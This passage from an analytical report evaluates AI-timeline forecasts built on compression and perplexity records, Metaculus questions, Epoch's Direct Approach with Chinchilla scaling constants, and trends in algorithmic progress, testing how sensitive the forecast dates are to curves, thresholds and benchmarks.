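He put the date in the mid-2020s, with substantial uncertainty, and listed several weaknesses in his analysis. He had not estimated the entropy of each dataset, and the records on the website were incomplete. He had chosen straight lines without testing other curves, and some records came from models with extra training data. Even so, he said he would be surprised if a better analysis moved the date by more than 20 years. He concluded more broadly that either the trends would soon break down or human-level language models would arrive within a decade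 or two.

The median date passed without the scores reaching 0.6 bits per byte. The closest Wikipedia result in the compression research is the largest Chinchilla model's 0.66 on enwik9. That score doesn't count the size of the model's weights, and it benefits from the model's training on Wikipedia. The leading program on Mahoney's list in November 2026 scored 0.715. The straight-line extrapolations were therefore too steep for these files, though newer language models might do better.

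Barnett later acknowledged that the method overlooked important details. In 2023 he proposed another method that uses scaling laws and the amount of text a judge needs to tell a model's writing from a person's.

### The earliest plausible date

Alexey Turchin, who studies catastrophic risks, wanted to know how early dangerous AI might arrive, because preparing for the median date would leave a 50% chance that it came before people were ready. In his 2018 paper *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, he observed that the main measures of neural networks' performance had doubled every year since 2012. If this continued, the networks would reach a near-human level in less than a decade.

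Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, narrowed this to the mid-2020s and named two measures, the perplexity and parameter count of language models. For perplexity, he relied on Barnett's forecast. He also cited Branwen's, but thought a million times more computation would cost over a trillion dollars and become affordable only in the 2030s. His perplexity argument therefore added no new evidence, and one of its two sources pointed to a later date than his.

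For parameters, he compared networks with the human brain, which has 100 to 500 trillion connections between neurons. He expected language models to grow tenfold a year and reach 100 trillion parameters by 2024. Growth between the last two models on his list was much slower, from 175 billion parameters in May 2020 to 530 billion in October 2021. At that rate, a model with 100 trillion parameters would arrive in about 2028. DeepMind's Chinchilla research then supported training smaller models on more text, so there was much less reason to expect the growth to continue.

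Turchin put the probability of dangerous AI before 2030 at about 10%, and stressed that he was estimating the earliest date, not predicting when it would arrive. His definition included both AGI that could defeat people in most conflicts and AI that helped people build weapons of mass destruction. He admitted that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had clearly failed. His own estimate is hard to test because, even if it is correct, dangerous AI will probably not arrive before 2030.

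### Questions on Metaculus

The website Metaculus combines people's forecasts on questions with stated rules for settling them. In Metaculus' *Hutter prize* (2017), 91 people forecast when a compression method would achieve 1 bit per character on a 100 MB sample of Wikipedia. The question opened in July 2017, when the Hutter Prize record of 1.276 bits per character had stood for eight years. When the question closed in September 2019, the combined estimate was 21 March 2024.

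That date passed without such a result on the main public list. Reaching the target means compressing enwik8 to 12,500,000 bytes. In March 2026, the smallest version on Mahoney's list was 14,623,723 bytes, or 1.17 bits per character (1.19 with the decompression program included). The forecasters had expected much faster progress than in the preceding years. From 2009 to 2017, the prize record fell by about 0.006 bits per character a year, and at that rate it would have reached 1 bit per character in the 2050s.

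The question's status also depends on which rules apply. The program that scored 1.17 needs about 31 GB of memory, more than the prize allows. The prize stopped accepting records for the 100 MB file in 2020, when the best was 1.223. If a pretrained model's weights did not count, *Nacrith*'s 0.939 would have met the target in 2026.

The new programs of late 2026 may also have met the target. They reduced the record for enwik9 by about a sixth, and the same reduction on enwik8 would give about 12.2 million bytes, just below the target. The actual reduction on enwik8 is probably smaller, because a neural network has less text to learn from in the shorter file and the program takes up a larger share of the total. Metaculus has scheduled the question to resolve in January 2030.

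The other questions covered shorter periods. For a 2021 Metaculus question, 26 people forecast the best perplexity two years ahead on WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, excluding models with extra training data. The forecast was 15.5 and the result was 14.8, so progress was slightly faster than expected. The error was 0.07 bits per word, or about 0.01 bits per character.

The result is also a partial check on Barnett's forecast. At 5.6 characters per word, a perplexity of 14.8 is 0.69 bits per character, which was still above 0.6 eight months after his median date for reaching that score. But his forecast also covered models with extra training data, which might have scored better.

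In *Before January 1, 2026, what will be the highest compression factor achieved* (2024), Metaculus asked forecasters how far the Hutter Prize record would advance. Their combined estimate was 9.04, and the record at the end of 2025 was 9.03. The record had already reached 9.03 in September 2024, and the next prize-winning entry had to improve on it by at least 1%, to about 9.12. If forecasters could update their estimates after that September, their accuracy is less impressive, because an estimate of 9.04 then amounted to predicting that nobody would win again before 2026.

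Another Metaculus question was about when a language model would have "approximately human-level output". The estimate from 36 forecasters was 5 June 2024, with a range from May 2023 to February 2027. This is close to Barnett's mean date, but a forecast about the quality of a model's writing can be right even if a forecast about its prediction score is wrong.

### From a score to AGI

The Metaculus questions about compression and perplexity covered only scores. Several of the other forecasts also depended on the claim that a system with the score would have much wider abilities. That claim can be false even if the score prediction is correct, so the two need to be checked separately.

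| Forecast | Score and date | Score by late 2026 | What the forecaster expected at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldrson, 2007 | 1.3 bits per character, next prize winner | Reached in 2009 | Artificial intelligence |
| Shen and colleagues, 2017 | Word perplexity of 12, 2027 to 2037 | No comparable result | Sentences as believable as people's |
| Branwen, 2020 | 0.86 nats per token, 2027 or 2038 | No comparable result | Ability to do any text-writing job |
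| Barnett, 2021 | 0.6 bits per character, mid-2020s | Not reached on enwik9 | Automation of much non-physical work |

Baldrson's forecast is the clearest test because the score was reached without the arrival of artificial intelligence. GPT-3 later provided a second test, since it predicted text better than people did but could not do most of their work. Neither case refutes Barnett's claim about a model at 0.6 bits per character, because that threshold is much stricter than an ordinary person's score.

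Branwen argues for the second claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He asks how anyone could deny that a model understands everything if it predicts the next character as well as a person does "for every string". Matching a person on every string is a much stronger condition than averaging 0.7 bits per character.

Branwen's own examples show how little the average score may reveal. A model that always chooses the right pronoun for a character called Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", improves its score by less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes such as describing a living character as dead ten sentences later worsen it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen concludes that the last bits are the most valuable. A small error in a forecaster's threshold could therefore determine whether a model that reaches it still makes such mistakes.

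Branwen also had doubts about the argument, writing that it had always seemed to him "too much like a magic trick". A model might need more text than exists before reasoning saved enough bits to be worth learning, or it might use its capacity to memorise facts. GPT-3's ability to learn new tasks from a few examples persuaded him that prediction was working in practice.

Barnett's reason was that people can express most work, apart from physical tasks, as a problem of continuing a text. But he noted that if a prompt introduces a proof of a famous unsolved problem, the most likely continuation is a crank's proof or a hoax, even if a correct proof exists. Users might therefore need great skill to get reliable work from even a model that predicted text perfectly. He also expected the economy to be transformed some time after a model reached the human score, because high computing costs, slow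 adoption and regulation would delay the effects.

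## Can a forecast rest on how closely a model imitates human text?

Extrapolating to a human score requires a good measurement of that score, and the forecasters of 2007 to 2021 did not have one. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, avoided this problem by asking instead how much computation it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert could not tell from a person's, even over a long text. Epoch AI, the research institute where both worked, calls this the Direct Approach and has used it to forecast transformative AI, AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

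This method depends on how far the model's probabilities are from those of human text, not on how well people predict text.

### The loss that training can remove

The method starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The term with N is the loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss from limited training. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain if size and training grew without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues write that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". If it does, the rest of the loss is the KL divergence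 between human text and the model.

The other two terms never reach zero, so reaching E would take infinite computation. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Halving the term with N takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the term with D takes 11.9 times as many tokens, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much computation. In 2021 Barnett used an estimate of the entropy of English as his human-level threshold, which by this formula no model could reach. The Direct Approach therefore uses a target slightly above E, based on when a judge would notice the difference between the model's text and human text.

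### How much text a judge needs

Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time, knowing only that a person or the model wrote it, with even odds. An ideal judge knows the probability that each would write each token. If the next token has a probability of 0.02 for the person and 0.01 for the model, the odds that a person wrote the text double. If the token after that has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the odds fall by a quarter, to 1.5 to 1. The judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds reach 9 to 1 either way. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test.

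Each token adds ln(p/q) to the logarithm of the odds, where p and q are the probabilities that the person and the model would give it. If a person wrote the text, the average of this is the KL divergence, which is the reducible loss if E is the entropy of the text. The judge stops when the logarithm reaches ln 9, or 2.20, in either direction. Since the judge is right nine times in ten, the average at the end is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. This total must equal the average number of tokens times the average gain per token, so

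tokens needed = 1.76 / reducible loss.

DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the formula, its reducible loss is 0.083 + 0.163, or about 0.25 nats per token, so an ideal judge would need only about 7 tokens to tell its text from human text.

The derivation is exact for independent samples, such as marbles drawn from a bag, apart from a small overshoot at the end. Because the tokens of a text depend on one another, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the statistics of language stay the same and that one long sample is representative. They acknowledge that real language does not meet these assumptions.

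### Human judges and the upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of tokens, or other samples, that a particular judge needs to reliably tell the model's output from a human expert's. Their example is a chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves relative to a grandmaster. Nearly all games end before 250 moves, so a grandmaster would seldom recognise the program from a single game, and it probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

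A human judge doesn't know the exact probabilities and so needs more text than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor, which divides the effect of each piece of evidence on the judge's log odds. With a slowdown of 50, the judge needs 50 times as many tokens, or about 360 for Chinchilla. A judge who weighed evidence correctly but noticed only one fiftieth of it would need about as many tokens.

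To measure the slowdown, they proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and signal when they are 90% sure who wrote it. The volunteers would earn more for deciding quickly and for being right about as often as they claimed. Without such data, Epoch polled its own staff, whose answers gave a median slowdown of 53, with a 15% chance that it is below 10 and a 15% chance that it is above 290.

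Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model is at least as competent at a task as the people it imitates if a judge can't tell its work from theirs. The reverse isn't true, since a program can play Go extremely well in a style that no person would mistake for human. Imitating people closely enough to fool a judge may therefore be harder than doing the task, so they present the computation needed for imitation as an upper bound on the computation needed for the task.

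### The calculation for a scientific paper

Epoch took the writing of scientific papers as its test because it expected AI that automated science to be transformative. Suppose the paper has 10,000 tokens and the judge's slowdown is 50. The reducible loss must then fall to

50 × 1.76 / 10,000 = 0.0088 nats per token,

which is 28 times below Chinchilla's. If a developer divides the computation C between parameters and tokens in the most efficient way, the scaling law becomes approximately

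reducible loss = 1,070 / C^0.154.

Solving for C gives about 10³³ FLOP, nearly two billion times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The same formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ tokens of training text, over 25,000 times the 15 trillion used for Llama 3.

Barnett's central range was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 methods, and he thought 10⁴⁰ FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound. He suggested choosing the slowdown by asking how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently. Someone who thought it could write a coherent tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown between 10 and 50. The formula gives about 70 tokens for a slowdown of 10 and about 360 for a slowdown of 50.

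The answer also depends on the constants, which later proved to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the points in one of DeepMind's graphs and refitted the formula. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed, and rounding the published constants had made the fit worse. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

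| Quantity | Published constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (nats per token) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss (nats per token) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs for Chinchilla | 7 | 11 |
| Training computation for the paper (FLOP) | 10³³ | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| Training tokens for the paper | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |

The new constants reduce the required computation about 200-fold, mostly because they make the reducible loss fall faster as computation grows. Besiroglu and colleagues noted that Epoch's own upper bound relied on the old values and might need revision.

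The slowdown and the length of text matter even more. The relationship between computation and k-performance is a straight line only on logarithmic scales, although Barnett and Besiroglu describe it as linear. With the published constants, a tenfold increase in k-performance takes about 3 million times as much computation.

| Slowdown | Length of text (tokens) | FLOP, published constants | FLOP, 2024 constants |
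|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 5 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10³³ | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| 250 | 10,000 | 4 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 50 | 100,000 | 4 × 10³⁹ | 2.5 × 10³⁶ |

All the slowdown values in the table are within the range that Epoch's staff considered plausible. Barnett and Besiroglu hoped to improve on Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which compared AI training with the computation done by brains and by evolution and gave a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their own range is also very wide, but measuring the slowdown in an experiment could narrow it.

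### From computation to a date

Epoch AI built an interactive model that combines the required computation with three trends: spending on the largest training run, the computation that a dollar buys, and progress in algorithms. Better algorithms count as extra computation because they reach the same performance with less. Each simulation draws a value for every input and records the year when the available computation exceeds the requirement. The share of simulations in which this happens by a given year is the forecast probability.

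Epoch estimated with 80% confidence that the required k-performance is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, starting from the length of an average paper, about 5,600 tokens. The geometric mean of that range is about 21,000 tokens. Reaching it with a slowdown of 53 would take 10³⁵ FLOP under the published constants.

Epoch then shifted probability away from values near and below 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run by 2023, because some simulations required less computation than developers had already used. Epoch also moved every requirement two sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale, because the method gives an upper bound. A requirement of 10³² FLOP, for example, became 10³⁰.

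With its original inputs, the model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a probability of 70% by 2050. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute then replaced three inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests.

| Input or result | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
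|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run ($ million) | 60 in 2023 | 35 in 2024 | 60 in 2024 |
| Growth in spending (% a year) | 34 to 91 | 6 to 11 | 6 to 20 |
| Algorithmic progress (factors of ten a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 (%) | 70 | 38 | 49 |

Growth in spending made the largest difference, followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch's ranges for growth cover 80% of the probability and the tournament's cover 90%, so the two are not quite equivalent.

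The participants' own forecasts were much lower than the rerun's results. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts' inputs. When the organisers asked the two groups directly, the median answers were 3.75% and 16%, respectively. The organisers' question defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, a stricter test than writing convincing papers. The gap may therefore reflect doubts that such papers would soon transform the economy, as well as doubts about the method.

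The spending inputs imply very different levels of spending on training runs by 2026. In the superforecasters' forecast, spending grows to about $42 million, which is less than the $61 million that Epoch estimated for the largest run of 2023. At the middle of Epoch's original range, spending reaches about $260 million in 2026. Epoch's page now gives growth of 146% to 246% a year, which would raise that figure to about $1.5 billion. The new range may be a mistake, because the page gives historical growth as only 26% to 151%. If Epoch meant that spending would be 1.46 to 2.46 times the previous year's, growth would be 46% to 146%.

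The settings in the page's technical appendix imply that algorithms improve about 30-fold between 2022 and 2026. With that gain, $260 million spent on computation at 2023 prices is equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Cheaper hardware would raise this figure, but it is still less than a thousandth of the paper's requirement of 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP with the 2024 constants. The model's early dates therefore depend on simulations with a much lower requirement or faster growth.

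Different versions of the model have given different dates. In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reported a median of 2033. Epoch's page now gives a median of 2029 and an 85% probability by 2050. Epoch has changed several inputs since the original forecast, including the growth in spending, and says that the results are not its overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

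Convergence Analysis also tested how the median depends on the inputs. Requiring ten times as much convincing text moved it from 2033 to 2057. Assuming that human judges were only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076. In a separate version of Epoch's program, using the 2024 scaling constants moved the median from 2054 to 2044.

### Is the irreducible loss the entropy of language?

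The number of tokens a judge needs depends on how far the model's loss is above the true entropy of human text. Barnett and Besiroglu measure the distance above E instead, which requires E to equal that entropy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes E as the entropy of natural text, with a value of 1.69, but E is only the constant that makes a particular curve fit a particular set of training runs.

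Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, converts 1.69 nats per token to 0.54 bits per character, assuming 4.5 characters per token. The 2024 value converts to 0.58. Both are below Shannon's lower figure of 0.6. Liu notes that most other estimates are around 0.8, but many of those are upper bounds, so they don't contradict the lower value. Liu also found that the conversion depends heavily on how well the tokenizer suits the text.

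There is direct evidence that the entropy of long texts is lower than a short passage suggests. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four openly available models predicted the next token after different amounts of context. On web text, surprisal per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. It also kept falling on Wikipedia but seemed to level off on poems.

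These results extend Shannon's measurements, which stopped at 100 letters. They are consistent with Hilberg's proposal that entropy per character falls towards zero, but they do not confirm it, because the curve could still level off beyond 10,000 characters. The fall is also much slower than the data from short contexts suggested. When Scheibner and colleagues followed one model through its training, its predictions from short contexts soon approached their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly.

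A scaling law fitted to models with a limited context cannot include patterns longer than that context, but a judge reading a whole paper can use them. Suppose E is therefore 0.1 nats above the true entropy, a gap of only about 0.03 bits per character. A model with a loss of exactly E would have a KL divergence of 0.1 from human text. An ideal judge would need about 18 tokens to identify it, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 880. More computation could not raise these figures while the model stayed on the same curve. The target for the scientific paper is only 0.0088 nats above the entropy, so it would be out of reach if E were even 0.01 nats too high. The standard error of the 2024 estimate of E is 0.03 nats.

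Barnett accepts that E is the limit for one kind of model and one set of data, and that a short context window could keep it above the entropy of English. He argues that E should match that entropy for a sufficiently flexible kind of model, and that better measurements could replace DeepMind's constants without changing the method. This defends the method, but the figure of 10³³ FLOP still depends on the existing constants, and it isn't an upper bound if the true entropy is lower than E.

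### Does fooling a judge show competence?

The assumption that a model is competent if a judge can't tell it from an expert is most plausible when the judge is ideal. Any consistent fault in the model's reasoning would change its probabilities, and an ideal judge would eventually notice. A human judge with a slowdown of 50 misses most of that evidence. A model could fool this judge for 10,000 tokens while making mathematical errors that a better reader would find.

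The slowdown therefore makes the forecast date earlier when judges are worse, because fooling them takes less computation, even though the model's papers are no better. Convergence Analysis assumed better judges and so got later dates. The argument works only if the judge can notice every fault that would make the research useless.

Forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but objected to the way it represents human judges, because people who knew they were slow could correct for it. For example, if a judge gives all evidence one-fiftieth of its proper weight and stops at 90% confidence, the evidence by then favours one side by 9⁵⁰ to 1, so the judge would almost never be wrong and could safely decide much sooner. The version in which the judge misses most of the evidence avoids this problem. Sempere thought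 it more likely that people also mistake some signs of a machine for signs of a person.

Sempere also pointed out that a model might be almost indistinguishable from a person most of the time but occasionally make an obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. Suppose a model matches human text perfectly, except that at each token it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of writing something no person would write. Its KL divergence from human text is 0.0005 nats per token. The formula predicts that an ideal judge would need about 3,500 tokens to identify the model, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 176,000. But the model makes its first such mistake after 2,000 tokens on average, and anyone who recognises the mistake can identify the model at that point.

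The prediction fails because the scaling law measures how surprising human text is to the model. When the model is writing, the judge's evidence depends on how unlikely a person would be to write that text. Liu notes the difference and assumes that the two quantities are about equal for a model close to human text. They can differ if the model's remaining errors are rare and obvious.

The kind of text the model must imitate also matters. DeepMind fitted the constants to a broad collection of text, not to scientific papers. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web pages and on computer code, and again found that parameters and training tokens should grow in about equal proportions. This doesn't show that the other constants apply to scientific papers. A developer might also lower the average loss by adding text unrelated to science, without making the model better at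 research.

New research adds something that the papers a model trains on don't contain. Much of it also requires experiments, and a model could convincingly describe an experiment that nobody had performed. Barnett replied that he mainly wanted to estimate when models could reason reliably over long texts, and agreed that good reasoning might not transform science immediately.

The requirement may be too high, because post-training can improve a model's work without making it a better imitation of people. Barnett therefore lowered the upper bound by several orders of magnitude. The size of this reduction was a judgement, since nobody had measured how much easier it is for a model to work competently than to imitate people. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he centred his estimate on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation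 of three orders of magnitude. The article, which Epoch AI also published, gives a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

### Beyond the range of the data

In one part of its study, DeepMind compared models trained with equal computation, using budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 10³³ FLOP in the example is about 300 billion times more. Chinchilla showed that the general approach worked at about 200 times the largest of those budgets, but its training used less than a billionth of the computation in the example.

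More recent tests give reason for caution. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that DeepMind's formula became less accurate as the gap in computation between the fitted and predicted runs grew. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a different formula, reports that DeepMind's formula fits one large set of training runs almost perfectly, but that its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error within it. *Skaling*'s formula was more accurate within the range but only slightly better far outside it.

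A small absolute error can matter a great deal here, because E makes up almost all of the predicted loss at 10³³ FLOP. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) warns that with enough computation the formula gives nearly the same loss for every combination of model size and data, so extrapolating it no longer helps a developer choose between them. The Direct Approach relies on the formula in this region, where a judge's task depends on differences of less than a hundredth of a nat.

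The supply of text is another limit. Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that computation is growing much faster than the web text available for training. Developers usually respond by training larger models and repeating the data more often, but the paper found that both eventually made models fit their training text too closely. Stronger regularisation, which discourages this, let the loss keep falling as models grew, but only towards a limit set by the training method and the fixed data. The scaling law's term for data falls towards zero only if developers keep finding new text.

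Liu used the same method to argue that simply enlarging existing models could not produce AGI, which Liu defined as AI scientists whose papers pass peer review. To estimate the slowdown, Liu used a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading an estimated 30 to 50 tokens, which implies that they gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. The scaling law gives 0.14 nats per token for an ideal judge of GPT-4, so the slowdown is between 5 and 14.

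This estimate is rough because the game used several models whose losses the developers had not published. Players could also ask questions, which may reveal a machine faster than reading a text does. Still, the estimate comes from people's actual guesses, and it is well below the median of 53 from Epoch's poll.

With a slowdown of 10, Liu calculated that GPT-4 could fool a judge for about 150 words. A 4,000-word paper is 27 times longer and would take about 2 billion times as much computation. Assuming that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, Liu put the cost at 200 years of world economic output. With the 2024 constants, if GPT-4 can still fool a judge for 150 words, the same 27-fold increase in length would take about 100 million times as much computation and cost about ten years of world output.

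Liu's figure leaves out improvements in methods, while Epoch's model includes better algorithms that could greatly reduce the computation needed. The median limit in Epoch's model is a gain of about 160,000-fold over 2022 algorithms, and approaching that limit would take about 14 years at the model's median rate of progress. A gain of that size would reduce the 10³³ FLOP in the example to about 6 × 10²⁷. At Epoch's 2023 price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the training run would cost about $16 billion instead of $2.5 quadrillion. The scaling law provides no evidence about whether such a gain is possible, because DeepMind fitted it to one family of models trained with one set of methods.

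## How much does the date depend on the curve, the threshold and the benchmark?

The published forecasts used different data and methods, so comparing them does not show which choices mattered most. The effect of each choice is easier to see if we take one set of records and change one choice at a time. We use the Hutter Prize records because they are file sizes that other people have checked. The target is Shannon's lower figure of 0.6 bits per character, which means 7.5 MB for enwik8 and Hutter's 75 MB for enwik9.

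### One target, many dates

The simplest method uses only the first and last records of a period. Between July 2019 and September 2024, the enwik9 record fell from 116.7 MB to 110.8 MB, or 1.0% a year. To reach 75 MB, it must fall by another 32%, which at that rate would take 39 years, until 2063. If the record instead follows a straight line, falling by 1.14 MB every year, it reaches 75 MB in 2056.

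The dates in this table were calculated from the records for this report, and no forecaster published them. They show only how the date changes with the choice of curve, threshold and benchmark.

| Records used | Fall per year (%) | Date at a constant percentage | Date on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8, March 2006 to May 2007 | 8.9 | 2015 | 2012 |
| enwik8, March 2006 to November 2017 | 1.5 | 2063 | 2047 |
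| enwik8, May 2009 to November 2017 | 0.5 | 2159 | 2116 |
| enwik9, July 2019 to September 2024 | 1.0 | 2063 | 2056 |
| enwik9, July 2023 to September 2024 | 2.6 | 2039 | 2036 |
| enwik9 on LTCB, July 2019 to November 2026 | 3.5 | 2031 | 2030 |

The date depends far more on the choice of period than on the choice between these two curves. Two rows give 2063, but this is a coincidence and not confirmation from separate data. The enwik8 record was falling faster than the enwik9 record but had further to go.

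The date also depends on when the period ends. A new prize record has to beat the old one by at least 1%, so the record falls in steps, and a period that ends on the day of a step makes progress look faster. The prize listed no new record in the 21 months to June 2026. Including those months lowers the enwik9 rate from 1.0% to 0.7% a year and moves the date from 2063 to the late 2070s.

In the Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter writes that he realistically expects at most a 1% improvement per year for the next 20 years or so, a rate that also gives a date of 2063. He adds that someone might have a 20% breakthrough tomorrow, and something close to that happened in 2026. At 1% per year from the 2019 baseline, the record would reach about 95 MB in 2039. The leading program on Mahoney's list was already at about 89 MB in November 2026, although it ran on four processor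 cores and the prize allows one.

The series in the table's last row runs from the size that Mahoney lists for phda9, the prize's 2019 baseline, to the November 2026 leader's size. Fitting the prize records in September 2024 would have given a forecast of 2063, while fitting this series in November 2026 gives 2031. Using only the improvement from March to November 2026 gives 2027.

### An unknown floor and a borrowed target

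Both curves assume that the record can fall to 75 MB. But the compressed file has some smallest possible size, and progress may slow as programs approach it. One way to model this is to assume a floor and let only the part of the size above it shrink at a constant percentage rate. The curves below all pass through the same two enwik9 records, from July 2019 and September 2024.

| Assumed floor | Date for 75 MB |
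|---|---|
| None | 2063 |
| 60 MB | 2082 |
| 70 MB | 2105 |
| 80 MB | Never |

The records can't show which floor is right, because they cover only a small part of the distance to it. Theory doesn't help much either. The smallest possible size is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, but the Hutter Prize FAQ explains that a contestant who reached it would have no way of knowing. Nobody can prove a useful lower bound, because no one can establish whether some very short programs ever finish.

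Hutter imagines that a computer could in principle simulate the universe from simple initial conditions. A program of perhaps a few kilobytes could then run the simulation, find the text of enwik9 in it, and print it. This is useless to a contestant, but it means that the theoretical minimum compressed size could be far below any figure derived from Shannon's experiments.

The target has a similar effect on the date. The next table keeps the 2019 to 2024 rate of 1.0% a year and changes only the target.

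| Target for enwik9 | Bits per character | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 162.5 MB (Shannon's upper figure) | 1.3 | Met before the prize adopted the file |
| 100 MB | 0.8 | 2034 |
| 87.5 MB | 0.7 | 2048 |
| 75 MB (Shannon's lower figure) | 0.6 | 2063 |
| 43 MB (total awards reach €500,000) | 0.34 | 2119 |

Near the human range, each tenth of a bit therefore moves the date by 13 to 18 years. Shannon's figures are not accurate to a tenth of a bit, and they come from plainer text. Nobody has measured how well people predict the markup in enwik9, which makes up about a quarter of the file. If people could reach 0.6 bits per character on the clean text and 0.3 on the markup, their total would be about 66 MB and the date would be 2077. If they needed 1.0 on the markup instead, the total would be 87.5 MB and the date would be 2048.

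### A contest without the largest models

The prize's hardware limits stay the same for years. Hutter raised the limits on time, memory and disk space tenfold in 2020, when he also moved to the larger file. Between such changes, the record mostly measures how much methods improve with a fixed amount of computation. The FAQ says that the same algorithm compresses better with more time and memory, and that large transformers trained during compression have achieved the best results on both files but are too slow for the prize.

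Until early 2026, relaxing the hardware limits made little difference. In March 2026, the leader on Mahoney's list was at 107.3 MB and the best prize program was at 110.4 MB, a gap of less than three years at 1% a year. Whether a model's weights count toward the compressed size matters much more. Not counting its weights, the largest Chinchilla model had compressed enwik9 to about 83 MB by 2023, though it had the advantage of training on Wikipedia. The prize record would not reach 83 MB until 2053 at its 2019 to 2024 rate, so counting the weights or not can move the forecast date by decades.

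### What a trend in loss can measure

Records improve because people build larger models, collect more data and find better methods. Anyone who extrapolates a curve of records against time assumes that the combined effect of these causes will continue unchanged. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the causes. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank, with each model's size, amount of training data and date.

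They started from DeepMind's scaling law and let the effective size and data grow with time:

L = A / (N e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β.

N and D are again model size and training data, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. If a is positive, a newer model behaves as though it had more parameters than it does, and if b is positive, as though it had been trained on more data than it was. Fitting the equation gives an estimate of how fast these multipliers grow, which is then used to estimate how much less computation a newer model needs to reach the same loss.

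The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. With computation held constant, a year of improvement in methods lowered perplexity by about 10%, which reduces the loss by 0.15 bits per token. If a token is a word of 5.6 characters, this is about 0.03 bits per character.

Over nine years, such gains multiply to a factor of about 22,000. Physical computation grew about a millionfold in the same period, which is six of the roughly ten orders of magnitude of their combined growth. Larger models and more data account for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance, according to a separate calculation. A forecaster who extrapolates perplexity by date is therefore mostly extrapolating growth in computation.

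This is a better use of perplexity records than predicting when models will reach a human score. The formula above has no term for irreducible loss because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could not estimate one well from their 231 models. Adding the term barely changed the halving time. Their question concerns losses that models have already reached, so it does not depend on irreducible loss, but a forecast of when loss will reach 0.6 bits per character depends on it heavily.

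Even this estimate depends on the threshold. When the researchers tracked how much computation later models needed to match a particular older model, the amount halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes the same problem in image recognition. Better methods seem to matter little when old methods can easily reach the threshold with extra computation, but seem to explain nearly everything when old methods might need enormous amounts of it.

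### Does progress come from time or from scale?

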